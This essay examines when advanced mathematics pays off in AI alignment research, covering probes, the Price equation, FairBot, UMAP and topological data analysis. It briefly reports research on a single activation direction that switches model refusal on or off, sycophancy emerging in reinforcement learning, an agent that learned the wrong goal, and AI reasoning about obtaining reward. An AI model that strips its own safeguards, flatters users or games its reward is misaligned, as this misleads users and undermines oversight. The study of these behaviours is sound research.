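# When advanced mathematics pays off in AI alignment research

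## What alignment researchers want from mathematics

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Some definitions also require an AI's goals and values to match those of its makers, but scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current research therefore uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

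Engineers can build AI systems without being able to explain them. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a philanthropic funder's research agenda for 2026, compares developing the most advanced systems to alchemy. Mathematicians have begun to take an interest. Jacob Tsimerman, a recent Fields Medal winner, is leaving his university post for the AI company OpenAI and calls AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. The mathematics that might help ranges from ordinary linear algebra to some of the most abstract theories in the field, and it is hard to tell in advance which parts will be useful.

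### How a model comes to behave as it does

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers (an encoded sentence, say) and outputs numbers (a probability for each possible next word). It computes the output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, adds more adjustable numbers, and applies a fixed simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large network can have trillions of them. The values that pass through the layers for a particular input are the network's activations.

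Training sets the parameters. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, then nudges all the parameters that way. The trained network follows a procedure that nobody wrote and that people usually can't work out by reading the parameters.

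A low loss does not determine what a model has learned, because many different parameter values fit the same examples. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the experimenters moved it, the agent still went right. Moving right and seeking the coin had both earned full marks in training, so the training score could not distinguish them. A change of environment is one reason a model can do well in training and fail later. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds a badly specified reward, an adversary who searches for the worst possible input, and failures of human oversight.

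Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, but the scores can make a system look better than it is. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that scores well because its benchmark is full of short template problems, but the mathematician who wants to use it needs one lemma of a harder kind. Testing on examples held back from training does not help much if those examples reuse the same standard forms.

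A score also means little without a baseline, a simpler or established method to compare with the new one, and both methods need to be tuned with equal effort. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early in a model's training it is useful to apply reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers started from the same partly trained model and compared three methods: reinforcement learning alone, imitation of correct solutions alone, and the usual practice of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Comparing reinforcement learning alone with imitation alone isolates the effect of the training method, while comparing it with the usual practice shows whether it is worth adopting. They trained every version until it stopped improving, so that none did worse merely because its training ended too soon.

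An ablation removes or simplifies one part of a system to see whether that part was responsible for the result. Suppose a network with an elaborate new layer beats its rivals. Researchers replace that layer with a plain one and keep everything else the same. If the score does not change, the elaborate layer was not the reason the network won.

### Measuring, predicting, guaranteeing

Alignment researchers want to use mathematics to measure what happens inside a trained model, predict how it will behave in untested situations, and guarantee limits on its behaviour.

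Levine uses a small example of measurement. Researchers feed a language model the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table" and stop the computation at the last word, where the activations are a long list of numbers. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that researchers adjust until the sum is above a threshold for plural subjects and below it for singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, since the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations and checking whether "are" becomes more likely than "is".

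The method used for grammar also applies to behaviour that matters for safety. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that in several publicly released chat models a single direction among the activations indicates whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction switches refusal on or off. All of this is fairly elementary linear algebra, and more elaborate mathematics should be judged against it. The local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, is a more ambitious tool that measures how many parameter directions the data effectively pin down. Justifying it requires algebraic geometry, so one would hope to learn something from it that a probe or a loss curve does not already show.

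Prediction is harder. Suppose the trainers in the coin game move the coin to a random place in a small fraction of the training episodes. A good prediction would give the probability that the finished network still follows "move right" when the two rules disagree. Levine poses a one-dimensional version of this as an open problem. For linear policies, the simplest kind, a theorem establishes that the answer depends only on how the inputs are encoded, not on the random starting values of the parameters. For ordinary networks of finite size, the question is open even with two neurons in the middle layer.

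Some recent work comes close to prediction without quite getting there. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, took a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, and used it to track habits that a language model picks up during reinforcement learning although nobody rewarded them. Give every possible answer a score $s$ for how strongly it shows the habit, and let $T$ be the average score over the answers the model gives. One training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$. Probabilities still have to add up to one, so the average of $\omega$ is one, and the change in the habit is

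$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

In words: the habit grows by exactly as much as it goes together with whatever the training step favoured. If half of the answers show the habit, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.8, the habit rises from 50% to 60%, and the covariance is 0.1. (A second term enters if the scores themselves shift during training, as they can when the habit is a pattern of activations.)

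The habit in their main experiment was sycophancy. They gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group had no hints. They measured how far a wrong hint shifted the model's answer. When hints were right a quarter of the time or less, the shift ended near zero. When they were right half of the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. The control group serves as an ablation. Without hints in training, the model still learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of questions correctly, and did not become sycophantic. The formula's running total ended within 0.016 of the directly measured change, averaged over the runs in each group.

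That close fit shows only that the researchers can estimate both sides of the equation well from samples, because the equation is an identity that holds for any training step. Computing $\omega$ requires the model from after the step, so the formula could not have predicted which of three near-identical runs would turn sycophantic. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an accounting mechanism, which would need further assumptions about how the model changes before it could forecast anything. It may still be useful, because it connects the growth of an unwanted behaviour to what training favoured at each step.

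Others are working on the same questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for the pressures that make traits more common during training, and the researchers tested it on real training runs. The essay *Physics of RL* goes further by making a prediction that could turn out false. It uses a toy mathematical model to derive the hypothesis that more varied training makes an AI more likely to reason about how to get reward, as opposed to simply behaving in ways that earn it.

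The third job of mathematics is to provide guarantees, and Levine's best example comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, within ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. To see why, let $\varphi$ be the statement "both cooperate". If a proof of $\varphi$ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so $\varphi$ is true. This reasoning can itself be carried out in arithmetic, so "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever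 a statement of that form is provable in arithmetic, $\varphi$ is too, so both FairBots cooperate. Barász, Christiano and colleagues, who found this result, also showed that no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, provided that only true statements about what the programs do are provable in arithmetic. Duclaux and colleagues have since put this kind of game theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

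A guarantee of this sort covers every opponent, including ones nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can do. But it applies to short programs with a known definition, and nobody has such a guarantee for a large trained network acting in the world. ARIA, a British public research agency, funds *Mathematics for Safe AI* in the hope that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs may provide one. It has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this.

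### Formalisms and the price of a wrong bet

A formalism is a body of definitions, theorems and rules of calculation into which one can translate a problem. The Price equation and Löb's theorem each belong to one. Researchers hope the translation will make something easier to derive, compute or predict, but sometimes it only renames the problem.

Four formalisms have been used in machine learning long enough to have a track record. Topological data analysis describes the shape of a data set by its separate pieces, loops and cavities over many scales of distance. Sheaf neural networks work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships. They attach a space of possible values to each node and edge, with rules for carrying values from nodes to edges. Category-theoretic machine learning describes models and training procedures as processes that can be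 connected to one another, and studies translations that preserve those connections. Information geometry treats a family of models as a curved space in which two models are far apart if their predictions differ a lot.

In May 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical work on AI safety, and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, brought their two communities together online for six days of talks spread over three weeks, including lectures on sheaves, category theory and information geometry. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a typical conversation, in which someone from the safety side would say that they wanted to control AI, and a category theorist would ask whether the thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, himself a category theorist, sympathised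 with the questioners, but in most of the conversations he listened to, he heard no explicit attempt to move from questioning the concepts to providing tools. He thought that some of the lectures pointed towards tools, and proposed a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions were good for the job. Three weeks of first meetings is little evidence for judging a field, but people often make the same complaint about formalisms in general.

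In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) makes a decent counterargument that good science often needs the right language first, and that the present way of talking about language models is probably holding alignment back. If so, impatience with new vocabulary is a mistake too. But Betley judges a language by whether it helps people understand, predict and align models, which people can tell only after using it for a while.

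It can take years to become fluent in one of these formalisms, and that effort comes early. A grant may not last that long. *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* offers funding for one to three years, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another. PIBBSS and Iliad run a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment as one route into the field, after which residents are supposed to find money to carry on. Residents can start on a formalism in that time, but they are unlikely to learn whether it was the right one.

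Outsiders also find this work hard to judge. A theorem's name can suggest a stronger result than the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 is well known for the idea that successful control requires a model of the thing controlled. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that the theorem's notion of a model can be trivial, since on a simple task an agent may succeed by always doing the same thing, without predicting anything. Even experts can miss errors in proofs. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of the FairBot argument for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. Levine recounts how an AI model, checking a related problem in July 2026, found a gap in the proof that had gone unnoticed for seven years. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in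 Lean. A computer can settle whether a proof is right but cannot settle in the same way whether the theorem was worth having, and the people best placed to judge that are often those who have already spent years on the formalism.

Funding an approach that yields nothing also leaves other work undone, because another applicant loses the place. For the first round of its Alignment Project, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project's fund for alignment research now stands at £27 million. The first screening covered relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Feasibility and actionability are the criteria closest to whether a formalism will yield anything, but an assessor who does not know the formalism must take the applicant's word for much of both.

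AI has, if anything, made the problem more acute. While preparing his survey, Levine let a model run overnight, and it produced about 200 pages of open problems. He then had another model check whether they were actually open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Now that questions and proofs are so easy to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding which theorems "deserve the effort", which Levine calls an old question.

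A funder may have to choose between a proposal to apply a deep theory that few people understand and one to refine a probe, before either has produced results. A doctoral student choosing a subject is in the same position, with several years of their own work at stake. All they have for judging whether the mathematics will be useful is a set of definitions, perhaps some theorems, a demonstration on a small example and the researchers' enthusiasm. They need to know which of these early signs have been more common in research that produced useful results than in research that didn't.

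## What counts as a pay-off and what counts as renaming

When mathematics helps with a problem from outside mathematics, people translate the problem into mathematical terms, derive something there, and translate the result back into a statement about what they were studying. This description comes from *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics* (Bueno and Colyvan, 2011). In their book-length version, Bueno and French call the three steps immersion, inference and interpretation.

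The FairBot result went through all three steps. Barász, Christiano and colleagues turned a question about two programs into one about what arithmetic can prove. They answered that question with Löb's theorem, and the answer translates back into a fact about the programs. The middle step mattered most, since it is hard to see how anyone would have got the answer without the theorem.

Research is usually messier than this. *On the applicability of mathematics*, a thesis that tests the three-step account on the origins of general relativity, closely examines how Einstein's collaborator Marcel Grossmann fitted existing mathematical theories to a physical question. Bueno and French also stress that researchers may have to adjust both the mathematics and the physics to make them match.

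A formalism pays off on a problem when researchers use it to reach a result that would have been harder to reach without it, and the result still holds once they translate it back into the problem's original terms. "Harder" means that competent people would need more time without the formalism than they would to learn it and use it. A formalism only renames a problem when translating the problem into it makes nothing about the problem easier to derive, compute or predict. The same formalism may pay off on one problem and only rename another.

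The pay-off can be a tool, meaning a procedure that people use because it does better than the baseline. It can be a confirmed prediction that someone recorded before the observation and that did not follow from rival accounts. It can be a guarantee, such as the FairBot theorem, or an impossibility result, which saves people from searching for something that cannot exist. It can also be a shared language that lets people in one field use results from another, which is much of what category theory offers machine learning.

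Any of these can fail when the mathematics is applied to the original alignment problem. A tool may work for reasons that have little to do with the theory behind it. A guarantee may rest on assumptions that no real system meets. A shared language is easier to claim than the other two and harder to check, so it should probably count as a pay-off only when someone can name a result from one field that carried over to the other.

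### The restatement test

Suppose a formalism is a few years old and has produced some results, and two equally able teams are given the same new problems to solve. One team gets the formalism, with its textbooks, theorems and worked examples. The other gets only the results, with every formula and procedure written out in ordinary algebra, probability or plain English, and no explanation of where they came from. Both teams get the same amount of time, including the time the first team needs for study. If the second team does as well as the first, the formalism only renamed those problems.

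As a small example, Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to track sycophancy. The tracking requires the equation, but its main term takes one line to derive, and a team that had only that line could do the tracking just as well as a team that had read the evolutionary biology behind it.

Someone may be able to write the restatement only because the formalism produced the results first. The two-team experiment measures whether a formalism is still useful once its results are known, so a formalism could fail it and still have led to their discovery. The best evidence about a formalism's role in discovery is whether other people reached the same result without it. A funder assessing a new formalism should care more about discovery, since there are few results to restate yet.

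Renaming is also different from "mathiness", a fault that Romer described in his own field, economics, in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). A mathy paper mixes words and symbols but links them loosely, so the algebra seems to support verbal claims that it doesn't. Romer argues that evocative, ambiguous words serve factions better than precise ones do. He feared that if readers cannot tell mathiness from real theory, the market for real theory might collapse, because mathiness takes less work to produce.

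Renaming can occur without mathiness: every definition may be exact and every theorem correct, yet the work doesn't let anyone do anything new. A mathy paper, on the other hand, may contain a good algorithm. The popular reading of the Good Regulator Theorem is closer to mathiness than to renaming, because it draws a stronger claim from the theorem's name than the proof supports.

Mathiness is also hard to diagnose. Romer, following a critique by Krusell and Smith, gave Piketty and Zucman's work on inequality as a prime example. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, replied that the mathy paper was Krusell and Smith's. People can at least settle whether a formalism makes a task easier by trying the task with and without it.

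### UMAP: a success with a theory attached

UMAP is a hard case for these definitions because it is a very successful tool whose makers derived it from abstract mathematics. It draws maps of data that has too many dimensions to see. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784 dimensions. UMAP draws each image as a dot on a flat page and puts similar images close together. Biologists often use it for measurements of single cells. The original paper had 19,058 citations on Google Scholar by August 2025, according to *The Theory behind UMAP?* (Wegmann, 2026).

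In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) start by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a manifold, a surface that may be curved but looks flat from close up. Real data are rarely so even, so McInnes and colleagues make the data look even by giving each point its own distance scale, which is short where the data are dense and long where they are sparse.

But the rulers disagree with each other, and this is where the abstract mathematics comes in. A simplicial set describes a space as an assembly of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. In a fuzzy simplicial set, each piece also has a strength between 0 and 1 that indicates how firmly it belongs. The mathematician David Spivak had used category theory to construct a pair of translations between spaces with distances and fuzzy simplicial sets. McInnes and colleagues adapted these to finite data. For a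 point $x_i$ and one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$, the edge between them gets the strength

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance in the data, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is the scale of its ruler. Points outside the list of nearest neighbours get strength zero. A fuzzy version of set union then merges the two points' views of the edge into one number, $\mu_{ij} = 1 - (1-\mu_{i\to j})(1-\mu_{j\to i})$.

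The dots on the page get strengths $\nu_{ij}$ too, from their ordinary distances. UMAP is supposed to move the dots until the two sets of strengths match as well as possible, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[\mu_{ij}\log \nu_{ij} + (1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\Big].$$

The first term pulls similar points together, and the second pushes dissimilar ones apart. In plain terms, the claim is that the map reproduces how the parts of the data connect (its topology) as closely as two dimensions allow.

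Some of UMAP's design choices did not come from topology. McInnes and colleagues picked the total strength of each point's connections to its $k$ neighbours, $\log_2 k$, by experiment. To save computing time, they kept only the points and edges, which reduces the fuzzy simplicial set to a weighted graph. Their paper also has a section that describes UMAP purely as building a weighted graph and laying it out. They send readers without a background in topology to that section, but warn that it doesn't explain the motivation for a number of the choices.

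The tool itself is good. A later version of *UMAP* reports that it mapped MNIST in 87 seconds. The leading method until then was t-SNE, and the fastest version tested took 292 seconds.

### What UMAP really optimises

MNIST has almost 2.5 billion pairs of images, too many to compute a push for each pair at every step. The software takes a sample instead. It picks an edge with probability $\mu_{ij}$, pulls the two ends together, and pushes one end away from a few random points (five by default). Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this procedure minimises on average. The pull has the weight that the theory prescribes. The push on a pair should have weight $1-\mu_{ij}$, which is close to 1 for nearly all pairs, but its actual weight is

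$$w_{ij} = \frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n},$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the strengths at point $i$, $m$ is the number of random points per edge, and $n$ is the size of the data set. For large data sets this is tiny. On a set of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the largest actual weight was 0.0043. (Strictly, the sampled pushes correspond to a loss only after a small change to the program, which leaves the maps looking much the same.)

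The weaker push changes each pair's target, the value of $\nu_{ij}$ at which the loss is lowest, to $\mu_{ij}/(\mu_{ij}+w_{ij})$. With a push of 0.004, an edge of strength 0.9 has a target of 0.996, and an edge of strength 0.2 has a target of 0.98. Pairs with no edge have a target of zero. The targets therefore keep almost no information from the strengths except whether either point is among the other's nearest neighbours.

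Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the strengths, so that the furthest of a point's listed neighbours got the highest strength and the nearest got the lowest. The map of the worm cells hardly changed, and they thought the new map slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP squeezed the ring's band almost to a line. By the published formula, this result had a loss of about 70,200, worse than the 63,000 for scattering all the points infinitely far apart.

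Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) had already suspected this. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, they replaced UMAP's connection strengths with ones and zeros and got nearly the same map of MNIST. They also noticed that UMAP's loss, with a simplification that the software makes, is the same as that of LargeVis, a 2016 method. LargeVis starts from a statistical likelihood and needs no fuzzy simplicial sets. UMAP also took its sampling procedure from LargeVis.

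Later work agrees about the loss. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), which Damrich co-wrote, reports that the published loss gives far too much repulsion in practice. Confirmation from a separate group came in *ibUMAP* (2026), in which Chen, Xue and colleagues built a new optimiser partly on Damrich and Hamprecht's analysis. It computes the pushes from all points together instead of sampling them. On ordinary processors it was typically 3.3 times as fast as the standard software and gave more stable maps, with some loss of accuracy. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), by Islam and Fleischer, analysed the pulls and pushes directly and changed the pull so that clusters form more consistently from random starting layouts. Both improvements came from treating UMAP as forces between points, which is roughly the description the second team in the restatement test would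 have had.

### Did the formalism earn it?

Wegmann lists errors in the UMAP paper's theory, many inherited from an unpublished draft in which Spivak had warned readers about possible mistakes. One formula can divide by zero, and another defines a map that sometimes increases distances when it never should. Wegmann repairs the definitions and confirms that the edge strengths around each point follow from them. It remains unproven that these strengths act like probabilities or that the finished map matches the topology of the data, and Wegmann writes that the thesis "does not and cannot establish" whether the framework explains UMAP's performance. The errors do not count for much against the theory, since they were repairable. It is more telling that thousands of people used the software successfully before Wegmann fixed the errors.

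*Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) proves that every finite fuzzy simplicial set arises from a probability distribution over ordinary simplicial sets, and uses this to derive UMAP's weights. The result may supply the theory's missing link to probability, but it can't explain why UMAP's maps are good, because the software reduces those weights to yes or no.

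McInnes and colleagues argue more convincingly that the theory led them to their choices and would make the method easier to extend, for instance to data of mixed types. One choice was to start from a layout computed by an older method, Laplacian eigenmaps, and they credit this starting point with much of UMAP's ability to preserve the large-scale arrangement of the data. They also acknowledge work in which t-SNE, given a similar start, did as well on one measure of this. A theory that leads people to good choices is useful, even if the choices turn out to work for other reasons.

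It is hard to say how much the topology contributed to UMAP, because we can't know whether the method would have been developed in 2018 without it. The closest thing to a control is LargeVis, which arrived at nearly the same loss function without it two years earlier. On this evidence, the formalism deserves some credit for the discovery but little for the performance. UMAP is certainly a pay-off, but mostly of graph layout and sampling. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that its maps are good because the sampling happens to balance total attraction against total repulsion. UMAP's citations are evidence that it works, but finding out which part was responsible took experiments such as inverting the connection strengths.

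### When language is enough

Recasting old methods in common terms counts as a pay-off rather than renaming when it lets people apply a fact about one method to another. Böhm and colleagues did this with elementary calculus, by multiplying the attractive force in t-SNE by an adjustable factor. At 1 the result is ordinary t-SNE. At about 4 it looks like UMAP, at about 30 it looks like ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks, and as the factor grows without limit it approaches Laplacian eigenmaps. Varying one factor therefore connects four methods that had different motivations. Users also learn how to choose the factor, since raising it shows continuous structure better, such as cells passing through stages of development, and lowering it separates distinct clusters.

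Notation alone can transform a field, and good notation passes the restatement test. This answers the more general objection that a test which dismisses renaming would have dismissed some of the best ideas in mathematics. XLVII and 47 name the same number, but Arabic numerals let someone multiply 47 by 36 column by column with a small table of products, and Roman numerals have no such written method. Arabic numerals are a tool by the definition above, because they make results easier to compute.

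The test can miss the benefit of a language that changes which questions people think of asking. Betley's argument for a new way of talking about language models relies partly on this kind of benefit, which may take years to appear, longer than any trial with two teams would run. Still, the numerals would have helped a little on the first day, so it seems fair to ask advocates of any new language for one calculation it has already shortened.

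## Topological data analysis and whether the data has the right structure

Topological data analysis has its own calculation, persistent homology. It takes a set of points, or just the distances between them, and produces a list of bars, one for each component, loop or cavity. Each bar runs from the distance scale at which the feature appears to the scale at which it disappears.

### Four points in a square

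Take the four corners of a square whose sides have length 1. Start with a scale $r$ of zero and increase it slowly. Join two points with an edge as soon as the distance between them is at most $r$, and fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its edges are present. (Larger groups of points follow the same rule, so four points with all six edges become a solid tetrahedron.)

At scale 0 there are no edges, so the four points are four separate components. Nothing changes until scale 1, when all four sides appear. Three sides are enough to join the four components into one, and the fourth closes a loop around the empty middle. The loop lasts until scale $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, the length of the diagonals. The diagonals then appear, any three corners form a triangle, and the triangles fill the loop.

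The output is therefore three component bars from 0 to 1, one component bar that starts at 0 and never ends, and one loop bar from 1 to 1.41. A thousand points scattered near a circle would give one long loop bar and probably many short ones. Researchers traditionally interpret long bars as the real shape and short bars as noise.

The stability theorem guarantees that small errors in the data cause only small changes in the bars. If every point moves by at most $\varepsilon$, each distance between two points changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, so each edge appears at most $2\varepsilon$ earlier or later. To make this precise, match the bars of the two data sets with each other, and allow a bar to stay unmatched at a cost of half its length. The bottleneck distance $d_B$ is the largest shift or cost that the best matching has to accept. For data sets $X$ and $X'$ with lists of bars $D(X)$ and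 $D(X')$, the theorem is

$$d_B\big(D(X), D(X')\big) \le 2\, d_H(X, X'),$$

where $d_H$, the Hausdorff distance, is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The square's loop bar has length 0.41, so leaving it unmatched costs about 0.21. Moving the corners by less than 0.1 each therefore can't destroy the loop.

Adding a single point can remove a loop entirely. A fifth point at the centre of the square is 0.71 from each corner, so it joins all the corners at scale 0.71. When the sides appear at scale 1, they complete four triangles at once, and no loop ever forms. The theorem still holds, because the new point is far from the old data and this makes the bound loose. But real data often contains stray points, and people who use the method have to guard against them, for instance by averaging the distances to several neighbours. The theorem also gives no reason to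 think that the bars are relevant to the question someone wants to answer.

The calculation can take a great deal of computation. With $n$ points, the rule above can produce up to $2^n - 1$ pieces. Even stopping at triangles, a thousand points can produce 166 million triangles. Researchers rarely apply persistent homology to more than about 1,000 points or to anything beyond components and loops, according to *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026). In *Learning Significant Persistent Homology Features for 3D Shape Understanding* (2026), computing the bars for two standard collections of three-dimensional shapes took over 860 hours.

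*The Flood Complex* (Graf, Pellizzoni et al., 2025) presents a much faster way to compute persistent homology for points in ordinary space. The method picks a couple of thousand landmark points and divides the space between them into triangles and tetrahedra. It adds each piece to the complex once balls of radius $r$ around all the original points together cover it, so the full data set still influences the result. A cloud of a million points took about one second, compared with more than two minutes for a standard method. But the number of pieces can grow roughly as the number of landmarks to the power $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The timing tests stopped at five dimensions, while the activations of a language model have thousands.

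### Data with a real shape

A formalism passes the fit test if the data or problem has the structure it describes. Persistent homology describes components, loops and cavities, so it passes if the data has any of these and they matter to the question. Topology's most famous successes clearly pass the test.

Grid cells are neurons that help an animal keep track of its position. Each one fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice across a room. Theorists had proposed that the connections among these cells confine their joint activity to a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In 2022 Gardner and colleagues recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once in rats, applied persistent homology to the activity, and found one component, two loops and one cavity, as a torus has. They could not have found this by plotting the activity of a few cells at a time. The cells also kept their positions on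 the torus when the animals slept, which the theory predicted and rival models did not.

The second example is from 2008, when Carlsson and colleagues analysed high-contrast three-by-three-pixel patches of photographs. The most common patches lie near a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside. In hindsight, two angles give an elementary explanation. One is the direction of the stripes in a patch, and the other describes the profile of light and dark across them. Rotating the stripes by half a turn restores their direction but reverses the profile, so the two ends of the range of directions join with a flip. A funder who demanded a reason to expect this structure in advance might have rejected the project. It is probably fairer to ask for an independent check once someone reports the structure, which the two angles provide here.

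Advocates of topology often mention drug design. Papamarkou, Birdal and colleagues, in *Position* (2024), cite victories in the D3R Grand Challenges, a worldwide contest in computer-aided drug design, and forecasts of several variants of the COVID-19 virus about two months ahead. Molecules do have rings and pockets, so the fit is plausible. However, a contest entry is a whole system, and a win doesn't reveal how much credit the topological features deserve. (Wei, one of the paper's co-authors, also co-wrote one of the forecasts it cites.)

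### What the bars detect

In *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022) studied what the method is good at by testing it on artificial shapes with known properties, since it is hard to tell why it worked in a real application. To test whether it could count holes, they drew 50 clouds of 1,000 points from each of 20 shapes with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 holes. A standard classifier given only the ten longest loop bars already did well. With more careful tuning, persistent homology beat several baselines, including PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds. PointNet did badly when the test shapes were in a different position or orientation from the training shapes.

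The method also detected properties that are not topological. Turkeš and colleagues cut disks from surfaces of different curvature. Every disk is a single piece without holes, so topology alone can't distinguish them, yet the bars predicted the curvature better than the baselines did. Accuracy dropped when the researchers kept only the ten longest bars, so the short ones, traditionally treated as noise, held much of the information.

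Turkeš and colleagues' third task was to tell convex shapes from shapes with dents. They proved that a shape is convex if and only if, for every straight line and every distance, the part of the shape within that distance of the line is in one piece. This condition can be stated without homology, but the bars give a convenient measure of how badly a shape fails it. Persistent homology beat the baselines here too, except that PointNet matched it on simple regular shapes. They did not compare it with the best specialised method for each task, but they thought it remarkable that one general method could do all three.

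Since short bars can matter and long ones can mislead, researchers need another way to tell which bars reflect real structure. *TopologyUnderstandingNet (TUN)* (2025) presents a neural network trained to pick out the loop bars that correspond to real loops. In one example, the longest false bar came from a loop that ran mostly through empty space, away from the surface. The new network scored 0.9965 out of 1, but DeepSets, an older general-purpose network, scored 0.9933, so a fairly simple method could already sort the bars, at least on these shapes.

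Graf and colleagues came close to testing fit directly. They used the same topological method on five collections of three-dimensional objects and compared it with three neural networks, including PointNet++, a successor to PointNet. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the classes, so guessing between two classes gives 50%.

| Objects to classify | Classes | Persistent homology | Best neural network |
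|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blocks with 10 or 20 cavities | 2 | 98% | 51% |
| Simulated porous rock | 2 | 88% | 54% |
| Corals | 2 | 77% | 59% |
| Machine parts | 11 | 74% | 77% |
| Simple everyday objects (ModelNet10) | 10 | 72% | 94% |

Topological methods did much better than the networks where the classes differed in their holes and fine surface structure, but scored more than 20 points lower on simple objects with few characteristic holes. The comparison somewhat favors topology, because the networks received only 2,000 points per object, too few to show a small cavity, and Graf and colleagues designed the blocks to show where topology helps. Even so, someone could have guessed roughly this ranking from a description of the objects, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the fit test early.

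### Networks designed for topology

Topological deep learning goes further and designs neural networks around topological structure. Most of these networks extend message passing, the usual method for graphs. In an ordinary graph network, each node holds a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of its neighbours. In the higher-order version, edges, triangles and larger pieces hold numbers too, and exchange them with the pieces they touch. (Sheaf-based networks also belong to this field.)

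Standard networks of this type miss some of the most basic topology. *Topological Blindspots* (Eitan, Gelberg and colleagues, 2024) proved that for each of four properties, there are two objects that differ in that property but always get the same output. The properties are diameter, orientability (whether a surface has two distinct sides), planarity (whether the object fits in a flat plane) and homology (the count of components, loops and cavities).

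The argument for orientability compares a cylinder with a Möbius strip. Joining the ends of a strip of squares makes a cylinder, and joining the ends of an identical strip with a half twist makes a Möbius strip, which has only one side. A cylinder made from a strip twice as long can wrap twice around either one. On the Möbius strip, two half twists bring it back to where it began. In both cases, each square of the long cylinder has the same arrangement of neighbours as the square it lands on. Message passing uses only neighbours, so if all the squares start with the same numbers, each square and the one beneath it still agree after any number of rounds. The cylinder and the Möbius strip therefore both match the long cylinder, and the network can't tell them apart, even with longer training or more data.

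Extra information, such as coordinates, can make it possible to tell such shapes apart, and so can a better network. Eitan and colleagues built one that separates the cylinder from the Möbius strip. It also distinguished every pair in a test on objects made of tori, where standard higher-order message passing distinguished none. It counted cavities in structures built from molecules correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 82% for the best standard network they tried.

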